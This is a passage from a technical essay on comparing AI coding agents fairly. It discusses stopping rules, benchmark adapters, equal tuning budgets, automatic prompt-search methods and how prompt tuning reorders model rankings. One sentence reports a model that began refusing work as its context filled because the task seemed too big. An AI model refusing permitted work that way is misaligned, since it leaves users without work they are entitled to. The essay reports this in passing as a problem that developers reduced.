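Starace and colleagues concluded that the prompts they had tuned for IterativeAgent were "differentially suited" to OpenAI's o-series models. They deserve credit for pointing out that their own company's models had benefited. But they changed both the prompts and the stopping rule, so one can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. To separate the effects, they would have needed to test the original prompts without early stopping and the new prompts with early stopping allowed. They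 suspected that Claude might beat o1's 24.4% if it used BasicAgent and couldn't stop early, but they didn't report testing this. Cost may have been a reason, since they estimated that running o1 in IterativeAgent once on all 20 papers cost $8,000 before grading.

A ban on stopping early would help o1 because it often ended its runs with hours left. Claude had less to gain because it already tended to keep working. Its score may have dropped because the instruction to work in small steps disrupted a method that suited it better, or because Claude damaged finished work when it had to continue. More time alone probably did not account for all of o1's improvement, since extending its limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

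Both o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have long been superseded, and their scores don't show how current agents would perform. But the same problem can still occur with newer models. An easily checked warning sign is that one configuration regularly finishes with most of its budget unused while another works to the limit, so every comparison should report how much of the budget each configuration used. In a comparison of products, early stopping should stay because it is part of what the buyer gets. In a comparison of models, the evaluator can run each model with both stopping rules and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should publish both results.

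### Claw-SWE-Bench and the missing adapter

An agent with an adequate prompt and a capable model can still fail nearly every task if it can't deliver its work in the form the benchmark scores. SWE-bench scores a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove from the code and the lines to add. Coding harnesses such as SWE-agent routinely produce one. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, may finish with a written explanation instead, and it can leave its own session files among the code. To take part, it needs an adapter, which is software that connects a harness to the benchmark.

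Zheng and colleagues measured how much the adapter matters by running OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 on all 350 tasks with two adapters, one minimal and one full. The minimal adapter put OpenClaw in the right container, sent it the bug report, blocked unfair web searches and required the model to write the patch itself in its final reply. The full adapter had the model edit the files directly. When the model finished or ran out of time, the benchmark's software compared the files with the originals, removed irrelevant files and produced the patch.

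With the minimal adapter, OpenClaw passed 67 tasks, or 19.1%. With the full one it passed 257, or 73.4%.

Most of the failures with the minimal adapter came from patches that could not be applied, and had little to do with whether the model could fix the bug. A handwritten patch needs correct line numbers and exact surrounding text, and a small slip can make it unusable. With the minimal adapter, the scoring program could not apply the patch on 69.1% of the tasks, compared with fewer than 1.5% with the full adapter. OpenClaw passed 67 of the roughly 108 tasks that remained with the minimal adapter, or 62%, which is much closer to its score with the full adapter. These tasks may have been easier than average, because a short fix is also easier to write out by hand. The full adapter also changed the prompt and prepared the code differently, so Zheng and colleagues caution against crediting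 the whole 54-point gain to any one part.

If OpenClaw had entered a comparison with only the minimal adapter, a reader would probably have concluded that it was bad at programming. The evaluator can catch an adapter problem like this in the pilot by counting how many of each agent's attempts produce something the benchmark can score. If one agent falls far below the others, its adapter needs repair before its pass rate can be used to judge its programming. The full adapter collects the work from the files, so agents don't need to finish in the same way.

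A flaw in the test environment can also distort a comparison, even when it is the same for every agent. Zheng and colleagues found that some containers still held the project's later history, including the developers' fix, which an agent could find with an ordinary Git command. They removed that history and reran nine models on the 300 affected tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 84.7% to 76.7%, while GPT-5.5 changed by about one point or less. On the full benchmark after the cleanup, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% and Opus 77.1%. Adding back the points each model lost would put Opus about five points ahead. Each figure comes from a single run, but the flaw may well have changed which model ranked first.

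With full adapters and the same task prompt, the five harnesses still scored between 60.9% and 73.4% with GLM 5.1, and between 38.6% and 66.0% with a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-flash. Zheng and colleagues attribute these gaps to the harnesses. Some of the difference could come from the adapters, since each harness needs its own and some may work better than others. OpenClaw, which the researchers had used as their reference harness, came first with both models. Before freezing the setup, an evaluator could ask each harness's developers to check its adapter and report anything that stops their agent from working normally.

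## Tuning a prompt for each configuration with equal effort

To compare agents after tuning, the evaluator has to find a good prompt for every configuration without favoring any of them. This requires separate sets of tasks, and the same starting prompt, search method and budget for every configuration. The budget is the hardest to equalize, because two agents given the same number of trials can cost very different amounts of money, and two agents given the same amount of money can get very different numbers of trials.

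### From the task split to the final score

The evaluator first divides the tasks into tuning, validation and held-out sets. Whoever rewrites the prompt may read the tuning tasks, along with the agent's transcripts and test results on them. The evaluator then picks the rewritten prompt that scores best on the validation tasks, and uses the held-out tasks only for the final score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared several search methods and let each one use the validation scores, but restricted access to the validation questions. This restriction makes it harder for hints about particular questions to get into the prompt.

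No repository should appear in more than one set. If the tuning tasks include Django bugs, the search might add the command that runs Django's tests to the prompt, or the name of the folder that holds the form code. Both would help with other Django tasks, so a held-out set that included Django would show a gain that users with other codebases won't get. If one project supplies a large share of the benchmark, it can go into the tuning set. Validation on other projects should then eliminate prompts that are too specific to it.

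Every configuration starts from the same prompt, ideally the frozen one from a shared-prompt comparison, since calculating the tuning gain requires each configuration's score with that prompt anyway. The evaluator also decides in advance which text the search may change. If the search may rewrite only the task prompt, each harness stays as its developers shipped it.

Sadjoli and colleagues applied the same search methods with the same settings to five models and used GPT-4o as the critic for all of them. A fixed critic keeps differences in prompt-writing skill out of the comparison, but its prompts may suit some models better than others. If each model rewrote its own prompt instead, the score would partly measure how well it writes prompts. An evaluator with enough resources could repeat the search with a second critic and check whether the models rank the same.

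A search can fail even when all searches use identical settings. In that study, a search for one model on one benchmark produced no new prompt. The evaluator needs a rule for such failures before the searches begin, and the obvious one is to keep the starting prompt and record a gain of zero.

When the budget runs out, the evaluator freezes the prompt with the best validation score for each configuration, then runs the configuration on the held-out tasks with both that prompt and the shared one. The evaluator runs this final test once, though it can include several reruns planned beforehand. If the evaluator resumes the search after a disappointing result, the held-out tasks have become validation tasks, and the next final score requires new held-out tasks.

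### How three automatic searches work

A person can tune prompts by hand, but it's easier to put equal effort into every configuration with an automatic method. In TextGrad, MIPROv2 and GEPA, a language model writes the new prompts. The methods differ in the input they give that model and in how they choose among its proposals.

TextGrad revises a prompt in response to written criticism. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) modelled it on the training of neural networks, in which numbers called gradients indicate how to change each weight, but TextGrad's "gradients" are text. The system first attempts a task with the current prompt. A critic model receives the result and an evaluation of it, and describes what should be better. The critic then uses the prompt, the result and this criticism to explain how to improve the prompt. A last call rewrites the prompt accordingly. If the system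 attempted several tasks, TextGrad joins the criticisms before rewriting.

One of their starting prompts told a model to think step by step and give its answer in a set format. The revised version told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

A revision can also make the prompt worse. Sadjoli and colleagues guarded against this by keeping a new prompt only if it beat the old one on up to 100 validation examples. Their search made 24 revisions, each based on five tuning examples, for a total of 120 tuning runs and up to 2,400 validation runs per model and dataset.

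MIPROv2 chooses instructions and worked examples from a fixed set of candidates. It is a version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. The method first runs the system on tuning tasks and saves the successful attempts as candidate examples. A model then reads a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the successful attempts, and writes candidate instructions.

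MIPRO then searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. Agrawal and colleagues used the heaviest setting, which has 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, or 324 combinations for a system with one prompt. Testing all of them on every task would take a lot of compute, so MIPRO tries one combination at a time on a small random batch of tasks. It uses a statistical model of the scores to estimate which instructions and examples tend to do well, and to pick the next combination. From time to time, it tests the most promising combinations on the full set of tasks, and it returns the one with the best score on that set.

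MIPRO writes all its candidate instructions at the start, so it can't use later failures to write better ones. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that searches of this type have this limit. They also found that choosing good examples usually helped more than choosing good instructions, except on tasks with rules that a few examples can't convey.

GEPA learns from failures throughout the search. It begins by scoring the starting prompt on every validation task. It then repeats a cycle:

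1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system with it on a few tuning tasks. Agrawal and colleagues used three.
2. A model reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages from a compiler, and writes a revised prompt.
3. The system attempts the same three tasks with the revision. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards it.
4. If the score improves, GEPA tests the revision on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

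When the budget is gone, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA's rule for picking a prompt in the first step keeps the pool varied. Suppose prompt A passes validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, and prompt B passes only task 4. B has a much worse average, but GEPA keeps it because no other prompt passes task 4. GEPA picks prompts in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best, so it would pick A three times as often as B. A revision of B might then combine B's useful instruction with better ones. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with this rule, and by 6.1 points when it always revised the prompt with the best average. In the second case, the search tended to get stuck on one early idea.

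Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA, which changes only the instructions, beat MIPROv2 on all six benchmarks with both models they tested. They think newer models are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own mistakes. None of the benchmarks involved a coding agent working in a repository.

### When every trial is a whole agent run

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark. This was affordable because each run needed only one or a few model calls. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA's searches on all six benchmarks cost a total of $86. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls in one run. At an assumed price of $1 per run, tuning one configuration on one benchmark with as many runs as GEPA used with Qwen3 8B would cost $1,839 to $7,051.

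GEPA spends most of its runs on validation, because it tests every accepted prompt on the whole validation set. It needed only between 79 and 737 runs on tuning tasks to reach its best prompt. Agrawal and colleagues suggest reducing validation runs by using a smaller validation set or a changing subset. Coding agents will probably require one of these, but a small set makes the choice between similar prompts less reliable. The three-task test is also cruder when an agent can only pass or fail each task, since a revision must pass at least one more of the three tasks to be kept.

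MIPROv2 has a different problem, because it needs successful attempts. To collect 18 successes, an agent that passes 60% of the tuning tasks needs about 30 runs, and one that passes 20% needs about 90. With a fixed number of runs, the weaker agent has fewer left for the search. A full agent transcript may also be far too long to include in a prompt as an example, so the instruction-only version of MIPRO seems more practical. TextGrad needs no successes, but the output of the failing tests is much more useful to its critic than a bare "failed", and reading long transcripts adds to the cost.

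In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for a real coding agent, GPT-5-mini in the harness SWE-agent. Their search method, also called CAPO, tries to raise the pass rate while keeping other measures below set limits. Here the limits covered patch size and the number of tool actions and files changed. When the prompts exceed a limit, the search gives that limit more weight in the next round. The search ran for four rounds on 10 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, and the final test used 30 others.

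The agent solved 5 of the 30 test tasks with the starting prompt, 5 with the prompt from CAPO, and 5 with the prompt from MOPO, a rival search method. With CAPO's prompt, though, the average number of tool actions fell from about 21 to 19, and the agent changed about 30% fewer files.

This is weak evidence about whether tuning can raise a coding agent's pass rate. Each test task was worth 3.3 points, so the test could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. An agent that solves one task in six would also probably pass only one or two of the 10 tuning tasks, which gives a search few successes to build on.

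Testing each candidate prompt required a fresh copy of the repository and a complete agent run for every task, so more tasks would have meant more runs. In their customer-service experiments, Dong and colleagues produced eight new prompts per round. At that rate, four rounds on 10 tasks would take 320 agent runs just to test the new prompts. The work required for each test also explains why MOPO was the only rival method in the coding study, though they compared several in their other experiments.

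An evaluator might save money by tuning a prompt on a cheap model and then using it with an expensive one, but this is risky in a comparison because the prompt may favour whichever agent is most like the cheap model. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. For someone building a product, the savings may be worth the smaller gain.

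### What "equal" can mean

To match their search methods by number of runs, Agrawal and colleagues counted the runs that MIPROv2 used on each benchmark and stopped GEPA within 10.15% of that number. Since both methods tuned the same model, the costs were also similar, at $76 for MIPROv2 and $86 for GEPA. When the agents differ, the same number of runs can lead to a much larger difference in cost. Methods given the same number of rounds can also run different numbers of trials. In the CAPO experiments, every method had the same tasks and measurements for each candidate, but MOPO's rounds involved more trials because it tested several new prompts for each one in its pool.

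Suppose an evaluator tunes two agents with a search like GEPA's. Agent A costs $2.00 per run and uses 0.5 million tokens. Agent B has a much cheaper model but a harness that sends more text, so each run costs $0.40 and uses 1 million tokens. Each proposed prompt takes six runs on tuning tasks, three with the old prompt and three with the new one. Half the proposals do well enough to be run on the 40 validation tasks, so a proposal takes 26 runs on average. Validating the starting prompt takes another 40 runs.

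With 20 proposals per agent, each agent needs 560 runs, which cost $1,120 for A and $224 for B. For the last row of the table, we assume that a person writes each proposal and waits for the results, which takes 80 minutes with A and 40 with B.

| Equal budget for each agent | Proposals for A | Proposals for B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 proposals | 20 | 20 |
| 420 million tokens | 30 | 14 |
| $560 | 9 | 52 |
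| 20 working hours | 15 | 30 |

All four rows show equal effort in some sense, but A gets twice as many proposals as B under one rule and about a sixth as many under another.

Counting proposals favours agents with expensive runs, because it ignores what each run costs. Counting tokens favours harnesses that send little text, and this advantage can be large. In Liu and Han's measurements, described earlier, Claude Code's first request was about twelve times as long as mini-SWE-agent's. Counting tokens also favours models with a high price per token. A token isn't quite the same unit for every model, because developers divide text into tokens differently.

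Spending equal money on tuning each agent favours cheap models. This is reasonable for an application team, because a cheap agent allows more experiments. But prices change, and a company that tunes its own model may pay much less than its customers do. The budget should also include wages. If the 20 hours in the example cost $100 each, the evaluator's time costs $2,000, which is more than the agent runs cost in any row of the table. Spending equal hours on each agent favours fast agents and whichever agent the evaluator already knows well.

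An application team should set the tuning budget in money, including wages, because money is what limits the team in practice. For a published comparison, it seems better to test an equal number of prompt proposals for each configuration on the same tasks. Others can repeat that procedure after prices change, and the evaluator can also report the tokens, money and hours used.

### An older version of the problem

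Machine-learning researchers faced this problem before they began tuning prompts. Before training a model, they have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. A new model may beat an old one only because its developers tried more settings. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each tuning budget, such as the number of settings tried. In its case studies, the budget consistently affected which model was best.

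The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose an evaluator writes five prompts for each of two agents and gets these validation scores:

| Invented agent | Five validation scores | Expected score with one prompt | Expected best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50, 52, 54, 56, 60 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| D | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

The expected score with one prompt is the average of the five scores. For two prompts, the evaluator takes the better score in each of the ten possible pairs and averages those. C is the better choice for someone who will try only one prompt, and D is better for someone who will try two. Reporting only the best of the five scores, 60 for C and 70 for D, would hide C's advantage with one prompt.

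In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) later proved that the original estimate is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) then compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. The two biased estimators led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better than the unbiased one did. Dodge and colleagues took this as a hint that low variance matters as well as low bias.

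These formulas suit prompts written independently of one another, because the order of the trials then doesn't matter. In GEPA and TextGrad, each prompt builds on earlier ones, so the evaluator can instead save the best prompt after, for example, 5, 10 and 20 proposals and score all three on the held-out tasks. If one agent leads at every point, the exact budget matters little. If the lead changes, readers can look at the budget closest to their own. Held-out scores are also safer than validation scores, because the best validation score among many prompts tends to overstate how good that prompt is.

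### Effort spent before the comparison begins

Equal budgets cover only the tuning done during the comparison. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz, who work on the harness of the coding tool Cursor, describe how much tuning can happen beforehand. Cursor supports models from several companies, and when it gets early access to a new one, its developers spend weeks adapting the harness to it. They start from the harness of the most similar model they already support, run tests to find where the new model makes mistakes, have colleagues use it, and adjust the harness until they are satisfied.

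The changes include separate prompts for different companies' models and even for different versions of one model. Heule and Katz found that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude is more tolerant of imprecise ones. One model began refusing work as its context window filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big, and changes to the prompt reduced this. An evaluator limited to 20 proposals might never encounter such a problem, let alone solve it.

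Some of the earlier effort went into training the model. According to Heule and Katz, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another. Either model can use either format, but it uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. This supports the guess that OpenCode has a good reason to offer GPT models a different editing tool. It also means a company's own harness may suit its model before anyone writes a task prompt.

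Earlier tuning can raise or lower the gain from tuning a prompt. A well-adapted agent may gain little because its developers have already fixed the easy problems. An agent that has had little earlier tuning may gain a lot from a few obvious instructions, and readers could mistake that gain for unusual responsiveness to prompts. But if that agent's problem is an unsuitable editing tool, perhaps no task prompt can fix it.

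Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer or application team benefits from the developers' work, so that work should count. For a researcher comparing models, it's a confound. The researcher can reduce it by using a minimal harness that nobody has adapted to a particular model, but can't undo the models' training. Giving the less-tuned agent extra budget wouldn't solve the problem either, because outsiders seldom know how many weeks of tuning the other agent had.

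### TransHarness and its untuned rival

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 1 December 2026) separates its tasks carefully but makes an unequal comparison. Its method, also called TransHarness, tunes both the harness and the text the model receives. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and a model then writes rules, each with a trigger and advice. For example, if a tool's output was cut short, the harness may add a reminder to read the rest before deciding that something is missing.

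Xia and colleagues tuned each harness on 100 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with each agent attempting every task three times. They then froze the tuned harnesses and tested them on two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. The tuning tasks came from 11 repositories, none of which is among the 91 in DeepSWE. Testing on different benchmarks is stricter than splitting one benchmark by repository, because the final tasks also differ in kind.

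Xia and colleagues compared four methods from the same starting point, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in mini-SWE-agent and the same 300 recorded attempts. Without tuning, this agent scored 73.2%. Keeping the tuning tasks separate from DeepSWE proved useful, because one method, Meta-Harness, gained 2.0 points on the tuning tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE.

| Method | New agent runs | Tokens for tuning | DeepSWE score |
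|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 200 | 798 million | 69.0% |
| Self-Harness | 1,000 | 4,226 million | 73.5% |
| RRSI | 40 | 389 million | 73.5% |
| TransHarness | 0 | 133 million | 76.4% |

The token budgets were very unequal, but TransHarness had the smallest, so a larger budget can't explain its lead. The token counts leave out the 300 recorded attempts, which all four methods shared. RRSI's score comes from a change that didn't meet its own standard for acceptance. None of its proposed changes did, so the researchers tested the one with the best score on the tuning tasks.

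The amount of tuning data also mattered. Harnesses built from 25 and 50 tasks scored 3.2 and 2.4 points below the untuned agent, while those built from 75 and 100 tasks scored 1.2 and 3.2 points above it. The 100-task version had somewhat different settings, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole difference. Still, an evaluator who stopped at 50 tasks would have concluded that the method lowers scores.

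Xia and colleagues also report that TransHarness beat GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in their table, by 2.4 points on DeepSWE and 5.6 on Terminal-Bench. But Astra's scores came from public leaderboards, where it ran in lightweight harnesses without any tuning by TransHarness.

| Benchmark and DeepSeek's harness | DeepSeek, untuned | DeepSeek, tuned | GPT-6 Astra, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, mini-SWE-agent | 73.2% | 76.4% | 74.0% |
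| Terminal-Bench, Terminus 2 | 84.3% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek Harness | 89.9% | 95.5% | 89.9% (in Terminus 2) |

On DeepSWE, Astra led the DeepSeek agent by 0.8 points when neither had been tuned. Tuning raised the DeepSeek agent's score by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 8.8), which put it 2.4 points ahead. Astra might well regain the lead if it were tuned too, because TransHarness raised the DeepSWE score by more than 2.4 points in five of the six combinations of model and harness that Xia and colleagues tested.

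On Terminal-Bench, the harness differed too. When both models ran in Terminus 2, a lightweight harness, Astra stayed 3.4 points ahead of DeepSeek even after DeepSeek was tuned. DeepSeek scored 95.5% in its own harness, where it had already matched Astra before tuning. Its 5.6-point lead therefore reflects both a change of harness and tuning that only DeepSeek received, and the interval for the gain from tuning also includes zero.

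These results support the narrower claim that a tuned DeepSeek agent can score higher than an untuned Astra. To find out which is better after tuning, someone would have to run Astra three times on the same 100 tasks, build rules from its own successes and failures, and test both models in the same harnesses.

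## How far prompts change scores and rankings

The TransHarness results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would regain its lead if someone tuned it too. Studies that compared rankings before and after tuning a prompt for every model give some idea of how often tuning reverses the order of two models. Most of this evidence comes from question answering, where each trial takes a single model call, so it may not hold for coding agents. The results also vary a lot, from one study where tuning reordered the models almost as much as a random shuffle would have to others where nearly every pair of models kept its order.

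### Five models before and after tuning

Sadjoli and colleagues found the largest changes. They tuned instructions for five models on eight datasets, three of them public and five from SAP's own business software. To compare the rankings before and after, they used Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of models. Five models make ten pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

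τ = (C − D) / 10

Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. It averages 0 for unrelated rankings. If seven pairs keep their order and three reverse, tau is 0.4. A correction for tied models changes the formula slightly, which explains some of the odd values below. The last column is calculated from tau.

| Dataset | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.11 | 4 |
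| OpenbookQA (science questions) | −0.11 | 5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.40 | 3 |
| Text-to-SQL (database queries) | 0.00 | 5 |
| Digital Assistant Routing | 0.95 | 0 |
| Copilot Help Docs | 0.53 | 2 |
| Copilot Consultancy | −0.40 | 7 |
| EDDE (data from delivery notes) | 0.40 | 3 |

The mean is 0.23. About 29 of the 80 pairs reversed, or between three and four in ten.

Tau doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models, so this is a weaker case against shared prompts than it sounds. A reversal between models at 90.1% and 90.0% counts as much as one between models at 90% and 60%. On OpenbookQA, more pairs reversed than kept their order, even though Sadjoli and colleagues note that tuning brought little benefit there because the models were already very good at the task. The models probably had almost the same scores, so a change in a few answers was enough to reorder them. Someone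 choosing a model would have lost very little by using the untuned ranking.

Changes in first place matter more. On GSM8K, model B was best with the original prompt and model D was best after tuning. D, an open model with 8 billion parameters, also beat a model with 123 billion. It came first after tuning with either MIPRO or TextGrad, so its win is less likely to be the result of a lucky search.

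Some of the gains came from correcting outright failures. On the delivery notes, model B had returned empty values because it didn't follow the instructions, and a tuned prompt fixed this. A careful pilot of the shared prompt might have revealed the problem without tuning for individual models.

The study is also small and hard to check. It tested five models from 2024, none a reasoning model, and Sadjoli and colleagues kept the models' names confidential. They ran each search only once. With five models, a random ranking would reach a tau of 0.4 or more about a quarter of the time, so the tau for any one dataset is weak evidence.

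### One instruction that brought most of the gain

HELM, a Stanford project that publishes leaderboards, usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran six models on seven HELM benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. The first was HELM's own. The second put the same instruction into the format of DSPy, a toolkit for building prompts. The third also asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The last two came from automatic searches run for each model. One searched for worked examples, and the other, MIPROv2, searched for examples and instructions together.

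Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% in the new format, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the searches. Of the 5.8 points gained, 4.8 came from asking for reasoning and 0.1 from the searches. A shared prompt can include a request for reasoning, so nearly all of the gain was available without tuning the prompt for each model.

When each model used its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. For example, o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.0% to 21.0% on medical calculations with HELM's prompt, but lost 34.7% to 35.3% when both used their best prompts. Claude also overtook o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4o overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K.

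All three reversals already appeared when every model got the same request for step-by-step reasoning. This is probably because o3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. On the medical calculations, the request raised Claude's score by 14.3 points and o3 Mini's by 0.2. HELM's prompt had therefore favoured o3 Mini, and a better shared prompt removed most of that advantage.

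The averages across benchmarks were much more stable:

| Model | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The order is the same in every column. Qwen gained 10.3 points more than o3 Mini, but it had started 23.1 points behind.

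The five shifted rankings are weaker evidence than they seem. Aali and colleagues picked each model's best prompt by its test score, which favours models whose scores vary a lot between prompts. They also ran each combination only once, and the confidence intervals on the averages extend more than 3 points in each direction. Claude's final lead of 0.6 points on the medical calculations could easily be due to chance.

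Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro, and two pairs of models changed order, which suggests a problem with per-model tuning itself. Gemini led GPT-4o by 6.6 points with MIPROv2 but trailed it by 3.7 with GEPA. Qwen beat Llama by 12.1 points with MIPROv2 and lost by 8.3 with GEPA. They conclude that the choice of method matters less than the fact that leaderboards can shift, but someone choosing between Qwen and Llama would get opposite answers from the two methods. Part of the reason may be that the MIPROv2 search had only 35 questions for tuning and 35 for validation on this benchmark.

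### When the order mostly holds

Tuning changes fewer ranks when the models start further apart. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues tuned prompts for eight models with six search methods. They ran each search three times and tested the results on 559 chess puzzles. These were the scores of the three strongest models:

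| Model | Starting prompt | Tuned with GEPA | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

Flash Lite went from third to first, and with the starting prompt it cost about a tenth as much per call as the others. Lesort and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model's response to tuning is worth measuring alongside its starting score. But no other pair of models changed places. Only two of the 28 pairs among the eight models reversed, which gives a tau of 0.86. The other five models started between 6% and 15% and gained two points or less, too little to catch the top three.

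Flash Lite's rise also depended on the search method. It would have stayed in third place if the evaluator had used only GEPA, which had the highest median gain across the eight models. No method raised Luna's average score, and one that adds worked examples to the prompt lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%.

The closest of these studies to programming is *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), by Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed. They tuned prompts for four small open models on four tasks: writing short programs and predicting a program's input, output or the error it would raise. The models answered directly, with no harness or repository. On held-out examples, the tuned prompts raised the pass rate by 3.5 points on average.

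Four models make six pairs on each of four tasks, or 24 in total. In the scores Faisal and colleagues report, two pairs reversed order. Both reversals were on input prediction, where Qwen3-8B gained 7.9 points and passed two models that had been less than 4 points ahead.

The average gain fell to 1.6 points when the models reasoned before answering. Many current coding agents use reasoning models, so they may gain less than the older models in these studies from advice on how to think through a problem. They could still gain from other instructions, such as when to stop or what to check.

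### Whether a tuned prompt works on another model

If a prompt tuned on one model helps every model about equally, an evaluator can tune once and share the result. If it helps mainly the model it came from, sharing it gives that model an advantage. Faisal and colleagues tested this by giving each model the prompts they had tuned for the other three:

| Task | Gain with own prompt | Gain with another model's prompt |
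|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors | 6.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Writing programs | 3.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Predicting inputs | 3.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Predicting outputs | 0.8 points | −0.7 points |
| All evaluations | 3.5 points | 1.3 points |

Models scored higher with their own prompts on every task, by 2.2 points overall. This is roughly how much bias an evaluator introduces by developing the shared prompt on one of the competitors. A bias of that size could change the rankings when scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found the top eight leaderboard entries within 14 tasks of one another, or 2.8 points.

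The prompts probably transferred as well as they did because much of their content was ordinary good advice that wasn't specific to one model. For example, one prompt for predicting errors told the model to trace the program with the actual values, check the number and types of the arguments, and report the first failure.

Transfer was less predictable in chess. Lesort and colleagues tried 49 combinations in which one model used another's prompt. Scores rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a system that can only choose among the legal moves, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average from the best method of tuning prompts on DeepSeek itself. Flash Lite's prompt, which had brought the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the other seven. Flash Lite's best prompts were mostly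 worked examples, which may suit other models less well than general advice. These figures may somewhat overstate how well prompts transfer, because the researchers chose each prompt by its score on the same test puzzles.

In some studies, prompts kept most of their benefit when moved to another model. In the experiment described earlier, prompts that Agrawal and colleagues moved from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini raised its score by 9.0 points. Prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it by less, 5.6 points with MIPROv2 and 6.1 with TextGrad. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. Prompts moved from three other models to Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a TextGrad prompt tuned on it directly. In both studies, the model still did best with a prompt that the better method had tuned on it. The tuning method can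 therefore matter more than the model a prompt was tuned on, which is another reason to use the same method for every agent.

In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the benefit of a prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did not carry over reliably to other models. The prompt brought DeepSeek-V3.2 to 100% on algebra, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5 did better on algebra with a handwritten request for step-by-step reasoning than with the tuned prompt. The percentages suggest that the test had only 36 questions, so one answer would change a score by almost 3 percentage points.

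A prompt tuned for one model can also fail badly on another. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar, choosing from about a hundred candidates per model. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 out of 100 before tuning, 52.3 with its own prompt and 23.6 with a prompt tuned on Gemini. With Gemini's prompt, it missed most of the errors. An evaluator who tested Qwen only with that prompt would have badly underestimated its ability to correct grammar. Qwen's small gain from its own prompt is less certain, because the researchers selected and compared the prompts on the same data.

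An evaluator who has already tuned a prompt for each of two agents can run each agent with both prompts. If one agent wins with both, the result doesn't depend on which prompt they share. If each agent wins with its own prompt, the winner of a shared-prompt comparison would mostly depend on which agent the prompt was tuned for. This check takes only two extra sets of runs and also shows whether one prompt is better for both agents.

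### Coding agents and missing information

The tuning studies described earlier don't establish how often tuning changes the ranking of coding agents. More direct evidence comes from studies that gave several agents different versions of the same tasks without tuning.

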